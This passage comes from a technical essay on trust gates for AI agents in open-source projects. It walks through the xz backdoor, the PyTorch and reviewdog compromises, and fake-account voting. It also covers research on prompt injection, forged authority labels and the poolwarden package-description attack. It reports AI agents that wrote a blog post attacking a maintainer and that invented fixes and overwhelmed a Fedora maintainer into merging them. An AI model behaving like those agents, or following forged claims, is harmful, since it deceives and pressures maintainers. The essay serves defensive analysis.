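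Most of the fake accounts did little besides starring. They rarely opened issues, commented or proposed code, which He and colleagues consider much harder to fake. A gate based on such activity would have excluded most of them. However, the data end in 2024, and language models can now write plausible comments and small code changes in bulk. About 15% of the accounts already had a more natural mix of activity, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether those accounts were real.

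Detecting the fakes helps, but less than limiting their influence. When He and colleagues tested their method on a known malware campaign, it caught 76% of the accounts involved. If it did equally well against 1,000 fake votes, about 240 would still count. It would probably do worse against an attacker who knew which patterns it detects and had the accounts act weeks apart. In the maximum-flow example, the limit of 2 holds even if nobody identifies any of the fakes.

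The campaigns had less effect on people than their size suggests. Only 78 of the 18,617 projects reached GitHub's Trending page in the five programming languages the team could check. Real stars rose slightly for up to two months after a project bought fake ones, then fell slightly. Visitors can see that a project has no discussion or users, but a gate that checks only the star count can't detect this.

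### Moltbook

The problem is worse where agents supply the votes as well as the posts. On Moltbook, a social network that drew wide attention in early 2026, AI agents post, comment, vote and earn points called karma. They also read one another's posts, so nearly everything there is open community content. Moltbook grew out of the popularity of OpenClaw, according to SecurityWeek. OpenClaw is also the agent that the unauthorized Cline release installed.

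The security company Wiz got into Moltbook's database through a configuration mistake. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents and only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. The site didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a simple program could have created millions. It also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, and a person could post as one with a single web request.

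If an agent on Moltbook read only posts with at least 50 upvotes, an owner with 88 agents, the average, could get any post past that rule without anyone else's votes. Running that many agents isn't necessarily an attack, and the average doesn't show how agents were spread among owners, so a few people may have had huge numbers of them while most had one or two. Counting one vote per owner would be better, though an owner's account may not be hard to duplicate either.

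Karma was no more reliable. One record that Wiz published, for an agent named KingMolt, showed 502,223 karma and 18 followers. That doesn't prove the points were fake, but it is unclear what they measured. The database also contained every agent's login keys, and until Moltbook fixed the database on February 1, anyone could rewrite any post. An attacker could therefore put their own text under the name of an agent that already had plenty of karma instead of building up their own.

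### Which gates can a crowd get through?

GitHub's integrity filter resists fake accounts well because it bases an author's level on roles and merged code, not on how many accounts support the author. A project could undo this protection by lowering the level it requires of people whose GitHub reactions count as endorsements. One thumbs-up is enough to endorse a post, so if any account qualified, an attacker could post from one account and approve the post from another.

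| What the gate checks | What an attacker with 1,000 fake accounts can do |
|---|---|
| A role granted by a maintainer | Nothing, unless a maintainer gives one of them a role |
| Stars on the author's projects | Add 1,000 stars |
| Karma or upvotes | Add up to 1,000 votes to each post |
| Downloads of the author's packages | Add as many as they like, without using the accounts |
| Account age | Wait, then post from any of them |
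| Maximum flow from the maintainers | Gain only as much as real members' links to the fakes allow |

Downloads are perhaps the weakest of these signals. Public package registries generally let people download without logging in, so a short program can inflate the count by fetching the same package repeatedly. Combining several weak signals makes an attacker do more work, but only as much as faking each one separately. An attacker who needs both stars and old accounts can buy the stars for $100 and wait two years for the accounts to age, which costs almost nothing.

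One hostile comment may also be enough to take over an agent's run, so a gate that lets in only two fake accounts could still fail. Flow scores are better suited to questions where numbers matter, such as which of 300 feature requests an agent should look at first. A role is a safer basis for deciding whose text an agent with access to secrets may read.

### When the crowd presses a maintainer

With a role-based gate, the attacker has to persuade the person who grants the roles. GitHub's software doesn't count how many accounts support a request, but a maintainer may well. A fix looks safer if a dozen users say it solved their problem. If users complain that a project is neglected, as several little-known accounts did in the xz case, an overworked maintainer may accept help from whoever offers it.

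Douceur's result about vouching applies here too. Three fake accounts can fool a maintainer who would trust a newcomer after three recommendations. Nobody seems to have measured how many accounts it usually takes. Hao He and colleagues warn that attackers could use a bought reputation to try to gain control of an important project, though they found no evidence that anyone had used fake stars this way.

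The damage depends on what the maintainer grants. A thumbs-up admits only one comment, while adding someone to the gate's list of trusted users admits everything they write from then on. If the user is on an organization's central list, a project can't remove them by editing its own file, because GitHub combines the two lists. The project can still block the user.

An attacker can also gain endorsements by posting many comments, without having to win over any particular maintainer. If maintainers mistakenly endorse one in every 500 hostile comments, a single comment will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 will get about two endorsements. Posting that many on one project would attract attention, but the attacker could spread them over several hundred projects.

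Maintainers can protect themselves by asking for evidence that doesn't depend on how many people support it, since fifty "same here" comments may come from one person. If a maintainer follows a stranger's steps and the program crashes, the report is useful even if nobody else has commented. The maintainer still has to read the exact text before endorsing it for an agent, because accurate steps can include a hostile instruction.

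Requests for a role need more caution because no single test can settle them. A maintainer can ignore supporters who have no history with the project and consult a colleague who hasn't been part of the discussion. It is also reasonable to delay the decision, since an honest contributor loses little by waiting another month and can keep proposing changes in the meantime.

Agents can make this kind of pressure more effective without anyone intending it. Suppose a triage agent reads comments from everyone and tells the maintainer that "40 users are asking for this change". The maintainer no longer sees that 38 of those accounts have never done anything else on GitHub. The agent's report should include that number, and ordinary software should calculate it from GitHub's records so that nothing the 40 accounts write can alter it.

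## Can an attacker earn trust slowly and then abuse it?

The best-documented case is xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on xz, became one of its maintainers and then hid a backdoor in it. By the day of the attack, Jia Tan's own account had the role and the record of merged work that an author gate checks.

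### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained xz since 2009, mostly alone and without pay. Jia Tan's first patch, dated October 29, 2021, added a small file of settings for text editors (Cox, 2024, *Timeline of the xz open source attack*). More harmless patches followed, and Collin merged the first of them on February 7, 2022.

On April 22, a stranger called Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that patches spent years there, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's. Kumar sent four more messages over the next two months, and another newcomer, Dennis Ens, joined in. Collin answered on June 8 that long-term mental health issues had limited what they could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Kumar's next message accused Collin of choking the project. Ens expressed sympathy, then suggested that Collin hand part of the work to someone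 else.

On June 29, 68 days after Kumar's first complaint, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan as early as May 19, so the pressure may only have hurried a decision that Collin was already considering.

Kumar and Ens were probably fake accounts. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved never appeared elsewhere online, even in data breaches. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) studied 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages. They found other accounts with similarly narrow activity, but no direct link between those accounts and Jia Tan. If Kumar and Ens were fake, the apparent crowd pressing Collin consisted of two fake accounts that sent seven messages between them.

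Jia Tan's authority then grew in small steps. By Cox's dates, Jia Tan joined the project's GitHub organization on October 28, 2022, began receiving its bug reports on November 30, and merged commits directly on December 30. In March 2023, Jia Tan published a release and redirected the alerts from Google's automated bug-hunting service to their own address. The project's website followed in January 2024. (Przymus and Durieux date some steps differently. In their timeline, Jia Tan created the GitHub organization in December 2022 and made a first release the next day.)

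Przymus and Durieux labeled each line that Jia Tan changed and found that documentation and translations made up the largest part, and less than half was code. They suspect that Jia Tan produced the translations with automatic tools, without knowing the languages. Such work attracts little scrutiny, but a gate that counts merged changes would give it the same credit as a difficult bug fix.

### The backdoor and its discovery

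In June 2023, another account, under the name Hans Jansen, proposed patches that let xz choose the fastest version of a function when a program starts, and Collin merged them. The change could pass as a small speed improvement, but it also gave the later backdoor a way to replace functions in other software. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether it was an honest contribution. Cox found no trace of Jansen elsewhere on the internet, except in March 2024, when Jansen returned to promote the backdoored version.

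On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor to the repository, hidden in two test files. Compression libraries need damaged files for testing, and reviewers can't read those files like source code. Version 5.6.0 came out the next day. Its download package contained an altered build script that wasn't in the public repository. The script extracted the hidden code when someone built xz for Debian, Red Hat or a related system.

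The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use xz, but several Linux distributions had modified it to load a system library that does. On an affected server, the backdoor replaced the function that checks login signatures, so anyone with the attacker's private key could run commands without logging in.

The attacker soon had to hurry. On February 29, a developer proposed stopping that system library from loading xz, which would have disabled the backdoor. Then Red Hat's testers began seeing memory errors that the hidden code caused. Jia Tan published a false explanation for the errors, changed the test files to remove the real cause, and released version 5.6.1 on March 9. Jansen asked Debian to adopt it on March 25, and Debian did so two days later.

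Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft who had no role in xz, discovered the backdoor after noticing that remote logins on a test machine were using too much processor time. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) shows a failed login taking 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then traced the problem to xz itself and alerted Debian on March 28, 33 days after the release of version 5.6.0. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but Przymus and Durieux know of no case of its use.

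Collin later had to review almost three years of Jia Tan's work. The review confirmed eight malicious commits, all from 2024.

### What the gate would have seen

The steps of the xz attack match GitHub's integrity levels closely enough to show how an author gate would have ranked Jia Tan's posts if the whole project had been on GitHub. However, the attack wasn't aimed at an AI agent, and much of it took place on a mailing list.

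| Date | Event | Days since first patch | Level of Jia Tan's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2021 | First patch | 0 | none or unapproved |
| February 7, 2022 | First merged commit | 101 | unapproved |
| October 28, 2022 | Joins the GitHub organization | 364 | approved |
| December 30, 2022 | Merges commits directly | 427 | approved, and can add files that rank as "merged" |
| February 23, 2024 | Adds the backdoor | 847 | the same |

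Cox notes that joining the organization gave Jia Tan no special access, but GitHub's gate ranks every member of the owning organization as "approved". An agent on the default setting would have started reading Jia Tan's comments two months before the first sign that Jia Tan could change the code.

Jia Tan would then have stayed at "approved" for 483 days without a confirmed malicious commit. An attacker who only wanted to put instructions in front of an agent could have stopped building a reputation in October 2022. Jia Tan's record kept improving until Freund's discovery, so nothing in it would have triggered a lower level before then.

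### Shorter climbs

Other projects have given out trust much faster. In 2023, security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan (who later found the Cline flaw) showed that they could take over releases of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. PyTorch ran automated tests on code that outsiders proposed, sometimes on its own machines. GitHub's default for such tests is a trigger gate based on earned reputation, which holds them for a maintainer's approval only if the author has never contributed to the project.

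Researchers got past PyTorch's approval requirement for first-time contributors by correcting a typo in a documentation file. Once a maintainer had merged the correction, they submitted a second change with a command hidden in the test instructions, marking it as a draft so that maintainers wouldn't be notified. PyTorch's machines ran the command. The researchers obtained tokens with access to more than 93 repositories and could have replaced PyTorch's official downloads. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain Compromise* describes the same weakness in other projects that test outsiders' code on their own machines. If PyTorch had required approval for every outside collaborator, a maintainer would have had to approve the second change before the tests ran.

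Reviewdog, which makes tools for automated code review, gave contributors write access without a person deciding who should get it. It automatically invited them to join a team with that access, and the team had 118 members in March 2025, according to StepSecurity. An outsider could therefore go from unapproved to approved with one accepted change.

On March 11, 2025, an attacker redirected one of reviewdog's version labels to malicious code for nearly two hours. The code exposed passwords and tokens from projects that ran it. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, says this may have enabled the compromise of tj-actions/changed-files, a much more popular tool that more than 23,000 repositories used.

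An update to Wiz's *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025) says that the attacker had taken over an existing member's account, so the automatic invitations were not the way in. Gil, Hahami and colleagues, in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, traced the theft to another project, SpotBugs. The attackers had stolen a SpotBugs maintainer's token and used it to invite a throwaway account as a member. That account then ran a job that exposed the token of someone who also maintained reviewdog. A role is therefore reliable only if the account that granted it had not been compromised.

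Some maintainers are glad to hand over a project. In 2018, Dominic Tarr gave control of event-stream, an npm package with around two million downloads a week, to a stranger who had emailed offering to maintain it. Tarr had stopped using the package years earlier and earned nothing from it. The new maintainer made a few ordinary changes, then added a dependency that was later used to deliver code for stealing Bitcoin from users of a particular wallet. Other developers noticed in November, a little over two months after the dependency appeared. A gate based on roles could not have blocked the new maintainer, because the legitimate owner had granted the role.

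### What each level costs to reach

The table gives a rough estimate of an attacker's costs based on these cases, assuming that a skilled developer's time costs $100 an hour and that Jia Tan worked ten hours a week. Both figures are guesses, and the true number of hours could be several times higher.

| What the attacker gains | Route | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at "none" | A new account | Almost nothing |
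| Posts at "unapproved" | A typo fix, as at PyTorch | Under $100, plus a wait for the merge |
| Posts at "approved" | One accepted change, under reviewdog's policy | Under $1,000 |
| Posts at "approved" | An offer to take over a neglected package, as with event-stream | A few thousand dollars |
| Posts at "approved" | A year of steady work, as at xz | $52,000 |
| Ability to add "merged" files alone | 427 days of work, as at xz | $61,000 |

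The same label can thus cost less than $1,000 on one project and $52,000 on another. An attacker who would settle for any agent with a publishing token will look for a cheap project like reviewdog. Only an attacker with a particular target has to pay whatever the label costs there. Even the full 847 days at xz would cost about $121,000 on these assumptions, which a government could easily afford, though a petty thief would struggle to.

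### When reputation deters betrayal

The usual argument for trusting a good record is that its owner has something to lose. Suppose that being trusted is worth v to a contributor each month, in income, standing or enjoyment. Next month's benefit counts for a little less than this month's, by a factor δ, partly because the contributor might move on. If they stay honest, the position is worth

v + δv + δ²v + … = v / (1 − δ).

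If they betray the project, they gain G once and lose the position. Reputation therefore deters them only if

v / (1 − δ) > G.

With v at $1,000 and δ at 0.98, honesty is worth $50,000. A contributor who cares only about money would leave a $20,000 secret alone and steal one worth $200,000. If the same contributor plans to quit next month, δ falls to zero and honesty is worth only $1,000, although their record looks the same to the gate. (Most people also have a conscience, which is probably why so few maintainers betray their projects. The model describes the others.)

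The inequality explains little about Jia Tan, who presumably never wanted the position for its own sake. For an infiltrator, v is zero or negative, because honest maintenance is just work. Taking the position away afterwards is no punishment either, since the name was probably invented. The infiltrator only has to compare the cost of the climb, C, with the likely reward. If the attack succeeds with probability p, the climb pays when

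p × G > C.

If the attack costs $121,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of success, the backdoor would have to be worth more than $1.21 million for the attacker to expect a profit. Working access to a large share of the world's Linux servers could easily be worth that to an intelligence service.

A longer probation raises C, but honest newcomers have to wait through it too. Early detection lowers p. Freund found the backdoor before it reached stable versions of Debian or Red Hat's systems, so more than two years of the attacker's work was wasted. The project that runs the agent also has some control over G. If the agent can only add labels, an attacker who spends a year earning trust gains only the chance to mislabel some issues.

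### Good behavior with occasional attacks

An attacker may want to keep using the account after the first hostile post. Many reputation scores average an author's past behavior, so a long good record can keep the score high despite some hostile posts. Suppose a gate admits authors with at least 95% good posts. After 500 good posts, an attacker can make 26 hostile ones before the average drops below 95%, and more good posts will raise it again.

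Scores can penalize lapses more heavily than they reward good behavior. If an accepted change earns one point and a hostile post costs L points, an attacker who wants to keep the same score needs L accepted changes for each attack. But the penalty applies only if someone notices. If people notice a fraction q of the attacks, the largest share of the attacker's actions that can be hostile in the long run is

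1 / (1 + qL).

With a penalty of 20 points and perfect detection, 1 action in 21 can be hostile. If people notice only a quarter of the attacks, the share rises to 1 in 6.

Raising the penalty to 1,000 points to prevent this would badly hurt honest people who are falsely accused. Suppose a contributor makes 200 good posts a year, each worth one point, and the system wrongly flags one post in 1,000. On average, the contributor would lose 200 points a year, as many as they earned. Any penalty also has a limited effect on attackers, because the most it can do is make them abandon the account and earn trust again with a new one.

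### The influence limiter

A better rule would make attackers do at least as much good as harm. Paul Resnick, co-author of the work on cheap pseudonyms, and Rahul Sami published such a rule in 2007 for recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from other people's ratings. They summarize it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008). The system keeps a credit balance for each rater:

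```
credit = c / n
for each new rating:
    shrink its effect until the most harm it could do is within credit
    when the target user later rates the same item:
        if the rating made the prediction better: add the improvement to credit
        if it made the prediction worse:          subtract the damage from credit
```

Here n is the number of fake raters the system should withstand, and c is the limit on their combined net damage. Suppose n is 100 and c is 1. A new rater starts with a credit of 0.01. If their ratings improve predictions by a total of 3, their credit rises to 3.01, and they could then do 3.01 units of damage with one dishonest rating. Their net damage would be 0.01, because they had already done 3 units of good. One hundred such raters could do at most 1 unit of net damage in total.

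In Resnick and Sami's method, raters earn influence by being right and don't need anyone to vouch for them, unlike in the flow scores that protect against crowds. Resnick and Sami also show that a rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly, and the guarantee doesn't depend on what share of the raters are honest.

The drawback is that the system loses some of the information honest newcomers provide. Their ratings have little effect at first, so even accurate ones earn little credit, and the credit grows like compound interest. If each good rating raised a newcomer's credit by 20%, it would take 26 good ratings to get from 0.01 to 1. To withstand 10,000 fakes instead of 100, the system would have to start newcomers at 0.0001, and they would need 51. In general, the information lost from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of n/c.

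Resnick and Sami proved that no other method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. It takes many ratings to tell a well-informed person from someone guessing at random, so a system that limits the guesser's influence must also limit the expert's. A system that could withstand an unlimited number of fakes would have to ignore everyone.

### When one act is enough

The influence limiter would not have stopped Jia Tan, because it caps an account's net damage over many items but sets no fixed cap on the damage to a single item. This makes sense for film recommendations, where a hundred good suggestions can make up for a few bad ones, but two years of corrected documentation don't make up for a break-in on someone's server.

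The rule also requires good and harm to be measured on the same scale. In a recommender system, both are changes in prediction error. A project would have to decide how many translated sentences equal one stolen publishing token, and any ratio that let ordinary contributors gain influence in a reasonable time would probably also let a patient attacker gain enough influence to do catastrophic harm.

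Feedback can also come too late to prevent harm. The limiter scores a rating when the target user rates the item. For the xz backdoor, the equivalent feedback took 33 days and came by luck. An agent that follows a hostile comment may publish a password within a minute, and subtracting credit from the author later doesn't make the password secret again.

Some contributions also become harmful only in combination with later ones. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that the limiter measures only a rating's immediate effect, so a rater could use one rating to distort later predictions and escape blame. Jansen's change to xz looked harmless when Collin merged it in June 2023, but the backdoor relied on it eight months later, whether or not Jansen intended that. A system that scored changes when they were merged would have given Jansen credit.

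A gate can't show an agent 1% of a comment, the way a recommender system can give a newcomer's rating 1% of its normal weight, but it could limit what the agent can do after reading the comment. Text from an author with little credit could go to a run that has no secrets and can only draft a reply, while text from a long-standing contributor could go to a run that can edit code. However much credit an author had, their text would not reach a run that can publish releases without a second person's approval. This rule would keep the limiter's main idea, that an account's past should limit the harm it can do, and add a cap on the harm from any single act, which the limiter lacks.

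### Agents that build a reputation

Jia Tan's year of work took a lot of effort mainly because a person had to do it. In February 2026, the software security company Socket described a GitHub profile called Kai Gritun that an AI agent was running. Within about two weeks of its creation, the account had opened around 100 pull requests, and more than 20 projects had accepted its changes. The profile had no disclosure that an agent was running it. This came to light when the agent emailed a maintainer to offer its services and cited its merged work as a credential. Socket reported nothing malicious in the code, and the purpose may have been purely commercial.

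In each of those projects, Kai Gritun would count as a past contributor and rank as "unapproved", the level that GitHub recommends for triage agents. If each pull request cost $5 in computing (a guess), the whole effort cost about $500, or less than $25 per project. A human attacker might fix one typo as cheaply, but would take much longer to do the same in 20 projects.

Low costs also let an attacker spend a long time earning trust in many projects at once. Suppose a patient, helpful agent has a 2% chance of getting write access to a given neglected project within a year. With 100 attempts on separate projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The attacker can't choose which project it will be, but may not care.

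Agents can also pressure maintainers, as Kumar and Ens did at xz. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library Matplotlib, rejected a small change from an account that seemed to be running on OpenClaw. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh for prejudice. Shambaugh didn't give in, but someone in Collin's position in 2022 might have given in to a dozen such agents.

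In May 2026, Adam Williamson of the Linux distribution Fedora found that an account belonging to the contributor Nathan Giovannini had been posting what looked like an AI agent's work. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* says the agent closed bugs and posted invented fixes. Williamson wrote on Fedora's mailing list that when people objected to one incorrect fix, the agent replied with generated arguments that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". The fix went into Anaconda, Fedora's installer.

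Giovannini replied that someone else had been using the account's credentials, according to a second Fedora message (2026) sent the same day. If so, the agent started with a reputation a person had earned and then added to it. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, a report by the Linux news site LWN, says the agent also sent pull requests to several other projects, which accepted some of them. Fedora revoked the account's group privileges. No published evidence shows that whoever ran the agent meant to plant anything harmful, but the episode shows that persistence alone can get bad code merged.

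### Can a project recognize a reputation farmer?

Crude reputation farming is easy to spot. Three months after the xz discovery, an alert on the Openwall (2024) security mailing list warned about accounts that approve or comment on long-closed pull requests, which makes them look involved in well-known projects. The alert advised maintainers to lock old discussions and report the accounts. A gate that counts only merged commits would ignore this activity, but a score that counts reviews and comments would reward it.

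An attacker who builds a reputation through real work is much harder to recognize. Looking back at the xz attack, Przymus and Durieux point to how quickly Jia Tan's apparent expertise changed and how much time Jia Tan put in as warning signs, but they concede that a skilled, enthusiastic volunteer often looks the same. The method that found fake stars on GitHub wouldn't help much either, since it detected accounts that did almost nothing else or acted in groups.

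A detector's error rates are hard to measure reliably because there are few confirmed cases to test it on. Even a very good detector would flag mostly honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 contributors are farming reputation, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest contributors. It would flag 9 attackers and about 1,000 honest contributors, so if the project banned everyone flagged, more than 99% of the bans would be mistaken.

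The list could still help a project decide where to look more closely. The project might require a second maintainer to approve a flagged person's request for write access, or keep that person's text away from agents that hold secrets until someone has read it. An honest contributor who was flagged would be delayed by a few days and might never know about the flag.

Przymus and Durieux also propose crediting automated changes to the tool that made them instead of the person who submitted them. Under that rule, Jia Tan would have received no credit for submitting machine translations. But the rule depends on contributors disclosing that they used a tool. The Kai Gritun account was itself run by an automated tool, and its profile didn't disclose this.

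## Is it enough to tell the model who is speaking?

A gate has to accept or reject an author on little evidence, since a patient attacker and a keen volunteer can have the same record. A less strict approach lets everyone's text in, labels each item with its author's name, role or record, and lets the model decide how much to trust it. The stranger's steps for reproducing a crash would then reach the agent, labeled as a stranger's. This only helps if the model gives the labels about the right weight.

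### How models weigh a stated reputation

Models respond to a source's stated track record. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took questions that four models had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. In one version, the prompt also gave the share of earlier questions the source had answered correctly. The higher that share, the more often the models followed the false claim. It is reasonable to trust an accurate source more, but the only evidence of accuracy here was a sentence in the prompt, which an attacker could also write.

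Models that are hard to mislead also tend to reject true corrections. In another test, half the claims were true and would have corrected a mistake by the model. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a suggestion from a source described as trustworthy 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 mostly ignored both sources and Sonnet 5 mostly believed both, so the label separated the sources much less than a gate would.

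A label that implies authority can lead a model to abandon an answer it knows is correct. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions that falsely attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". Seven of the eight models they tested gave up between 45% and 88% of their correct answers. When they varied the wording on five models, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and the word "verified" had the most. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, found that 11 models accepted wrong answers more often, and with more confidence, when the person endorsing them had more expertise.

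The labels that community sites could most easily supply are follower counts, account ages and karma. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models weigh such credentials inconsistently and sometimes irrationally. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined which comments Reddit's AI search tool, Reddit Answers, selects. An author's karma had no significant overall association with selection, and the odds of selection were about 22% lower for moderators' comments. Comments that were already prominent were more likely to be selected. The tool may not use karma, but an operator can't assume that an AI system will favor the people a community trusts.

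### Labels that an attacker can imitate

Labels can help against injected instructions. Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, sent hostile requests from one agent to another, with and without a prominent label marking the sender as untrusted. Without the label, the receiving model failed to refuse in 84% of attempts in the agent program OpenClaw and 74% in Claude Code. With the label, those rates fell to 28% and 13%. Han then added a line to the hostile message claiming that it came directly from the user. The rate in Claude Code rose to 52%, while the rate in OpenClaw didn't change significantly.

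A forged line can work because the real label is also only text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that writing style outweighs the official role marker when the two conflict. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested a made-up claim of authority on dozens of models and found effects ranging from very large to none.

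More information about identity can even make an agent less safe. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied coordinator agents that delegate work to other agents, one of which had a harmful goal. When they swapped the labels showing which agents belonged to the coordinator's own model family, the coordinator obtained the harmful agent's response nearly three times as often. Of the three defenses they tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently. The labels described software agents rather than community authors, but a famous maintainer's name could plausibly have a similar effect.

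### A real publisher makes a false claim

Even accurate, unforgeable labels leave a problem. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied an attack in which a publisher uses its own account and writes only in its own package's description.

An agent that has to add a package to a program finds two candidates. For each, it sees facts recorded by the registry, such as the date of the latest release, and a description written by the publisher. In one example, the package connreef had a release in August 2026 and 4.2 million downloads a week. Its rival, poolwarden, had its last release 14 months earlier and had 61,000 downloads a week. The agent still installed poolwarden, whose publisher had falsely claimed in the description that connreef's developers had frozen it and that poolwarden was its maintained successor.

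The description contains no instruction, so an injection filter has nothing to detect. An authorship check would correctly confirm that poolwarden's publisher wrote it.

Louck and colleagues built 72 tests like this one: 24 from PyPI (the main registry for Python), 21 from npm, 15 from Go modules and 12 from crates.io (for Rust). The tests use 24 pairs of packages. Each pair appears in three tests that vary how strongly the registry's facts favor the honest package, so the 72 tests are not fully independent. Without any defense, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package every time. The researchers then tried several ways of telling the model who was speaking and compared them with deleting the claim.

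| What the model received | Successful attacks, out of 72 | Choices changed between honest packages |
|---|---|---|
| Each description presented as its publisher's statement | 72 | 6.2% |
| The same, plus a warning that nobody had checked the claims | 51 | 9.3% |
| The claim wrapped in a disclaimer saying it must not decide the choice | 3 | 2.8% |
| The claim deleted | 0 | 2.6% |

Attribution alone made no difference. The model would attribute a claim to the publisher and then reason as if it were true. In one reply, it noted that the rival had a more recent release, then rejected it because the attacker's documentation "explicitly states" that the rival's developers had retired it.

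The disclaimer did much better, but an operator has to find the false claim before adding a disclaimer to it, and could then delete the claim just as easily. In the three attacks that got past the disclaimer, the model treated it as a warning from the registry about the honest package.

A cryptographic signature didn't help much either. The attack still succeeded in 69 of 72 tests when the attacker's package had a valid signature, and in 36 replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature proved who had published poolwarden, which has no bearing on whether connreef is frozen.

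The comparison of labels used only one model, and every attack already succeeded against it without labels. A model that is harder to fool might make better use of attribution. Thirteen other models, tested without labels, chose the attacker's package in 51% of decisions, ranging from 0 of 24 for GPT-5.5 to 63 of 72 for Mistral NeMo. Claude Opus 5 chose it in 10 of 24, a higher rate than several smaller models. When the researchers required a call to an installation tool instead of a written answer, Opus 5 chose the attacker's package in 43 of 72 tests and GPT-5.5 in none. A model can evidently resist this attack, but an operator can't assume that a large or recent one will.

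The attack was much weaker when the agent's task depended on a number it could see. In a product-listing task based on star ratings, false claims changed at most 7% of choices. But telling the agent to go by the package's release date and deprecation flag only reduced the attack's success from 72 of 72 attempts to 45. Sometimes the agent quoted both dates correctly and still installed the older package. Many useful claims in community discussions, such as "the maintainers have abandoned this plugin", are about things that no database records.

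### What an author is entitled to claim

Louck and colleagues propose checking whether the speaker is entitled to make a claim about its subject, a relation they call standing. Poolwarden's publisher may describe poolwarden but has no standing to announce that connreef is frozen. Checking whether poolwarden's publisher also speaks for connreef takes only a registry lookup, while checking whether connreef is frozen could require asking its developers.

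If s is the speaker, u is the subject of the claim and p is the kind of claim, the rule admits the claim only if

s = u, or s ∈ AUTHORITY(p).

AUTHORITY(p) is the set of parties that the platform trusts on that kind of claim, which might include recognized security teams for vulnerability reports. In the poolwarden case, the speaker is neither the subject nor in any such set, so the system deletes the sentence, keeps the rest of the description and asks the agent to choose again.

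A language model has to find the claims in the text, but ordinary code can then apply the rule. The check flagged all 72 hostile descriptions and only 6 of 645 pairings of real packages or products. Deleting the flagged sentence stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had worked on two models, and changed none of 348 choices between real packages. On the 13 other models, 44 of the 426 attacks that had worked still did after the deletion, partly because some models preferred the attacker's package even without its description.

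The researchers also told a model how the check worked and had it try to evade it. Of the model's 30 templates for hostile descriptions, 27 got past the check every time. But the templates they went on to test changed only 6 of 348 decisions, because wording vague enough to escape the check was usually too vague to persuade the agent.

Knowing where the text came from was no substitute for this check. CaMeL, a defense that tracks the source of every value an agent uses, either refused every honest task or stopped none of the attacks, depending on its policy. (CaMeL has no ready-made policy for package registries, so Louck and colleagues wrote these themselves.)

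Checking a speaker's standing misses some attacks. Publishers can still lie about their own packages, and they can suggest misleading rules for choosing between packages, since such a rule isn't a claim about any particular package. Models are also unreliable at finding claims in individual cases. Two models flagged a similar share of real descriptions, but they agreed on only two of the eight that either one flagged.

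A more serious problem is that the check can delete true warnings. If one developer reports that another's package contains malware, the report fails the check unless the platform has already given the reporting developer authority. To keep such warnings, the platform would need to list companies like Aikido, which spotted the chalk and debug takeover, in advance of any attack.

The same idea could work for issues and comments, although Louck and colleagues tested it only on package and product descriptions. A stranger can credibly report that a program crashed on their own computer, but not that the maintainers have agreed to turn off a security check. An author gate that gives each person a single level can't make this distinction. But standing doesn't protect against a dishonest insider. Jia Tan had standing to explain xz's memory errors, as a maintainer of the project, and gave a false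 explanation.

### Building origin into the model

In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) went beyond text labels and changed the model so that a token's origin directly affects how much influence it has. The application assigns every token to one of four "rings", and nothing an attacker writes can change that assignment. The rings are the operator's instructions, the model's own output, the user's input together with other trusted content, and untrusted outside content.

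The rings affect attention, the calculation that determines how strongly one token influences the processing of another. For a token i drawing on a token j, the modified score is

(qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ).

The first term is the usual measure of how relevant the tokens are to each other. The second depends only on their rings. It starts out strongly negative when the user's or the model's tokens attend to untrusted ones, and training then adjusts it. A value of −5, for instance, would reduce an untrusted token's weight relative to the others by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

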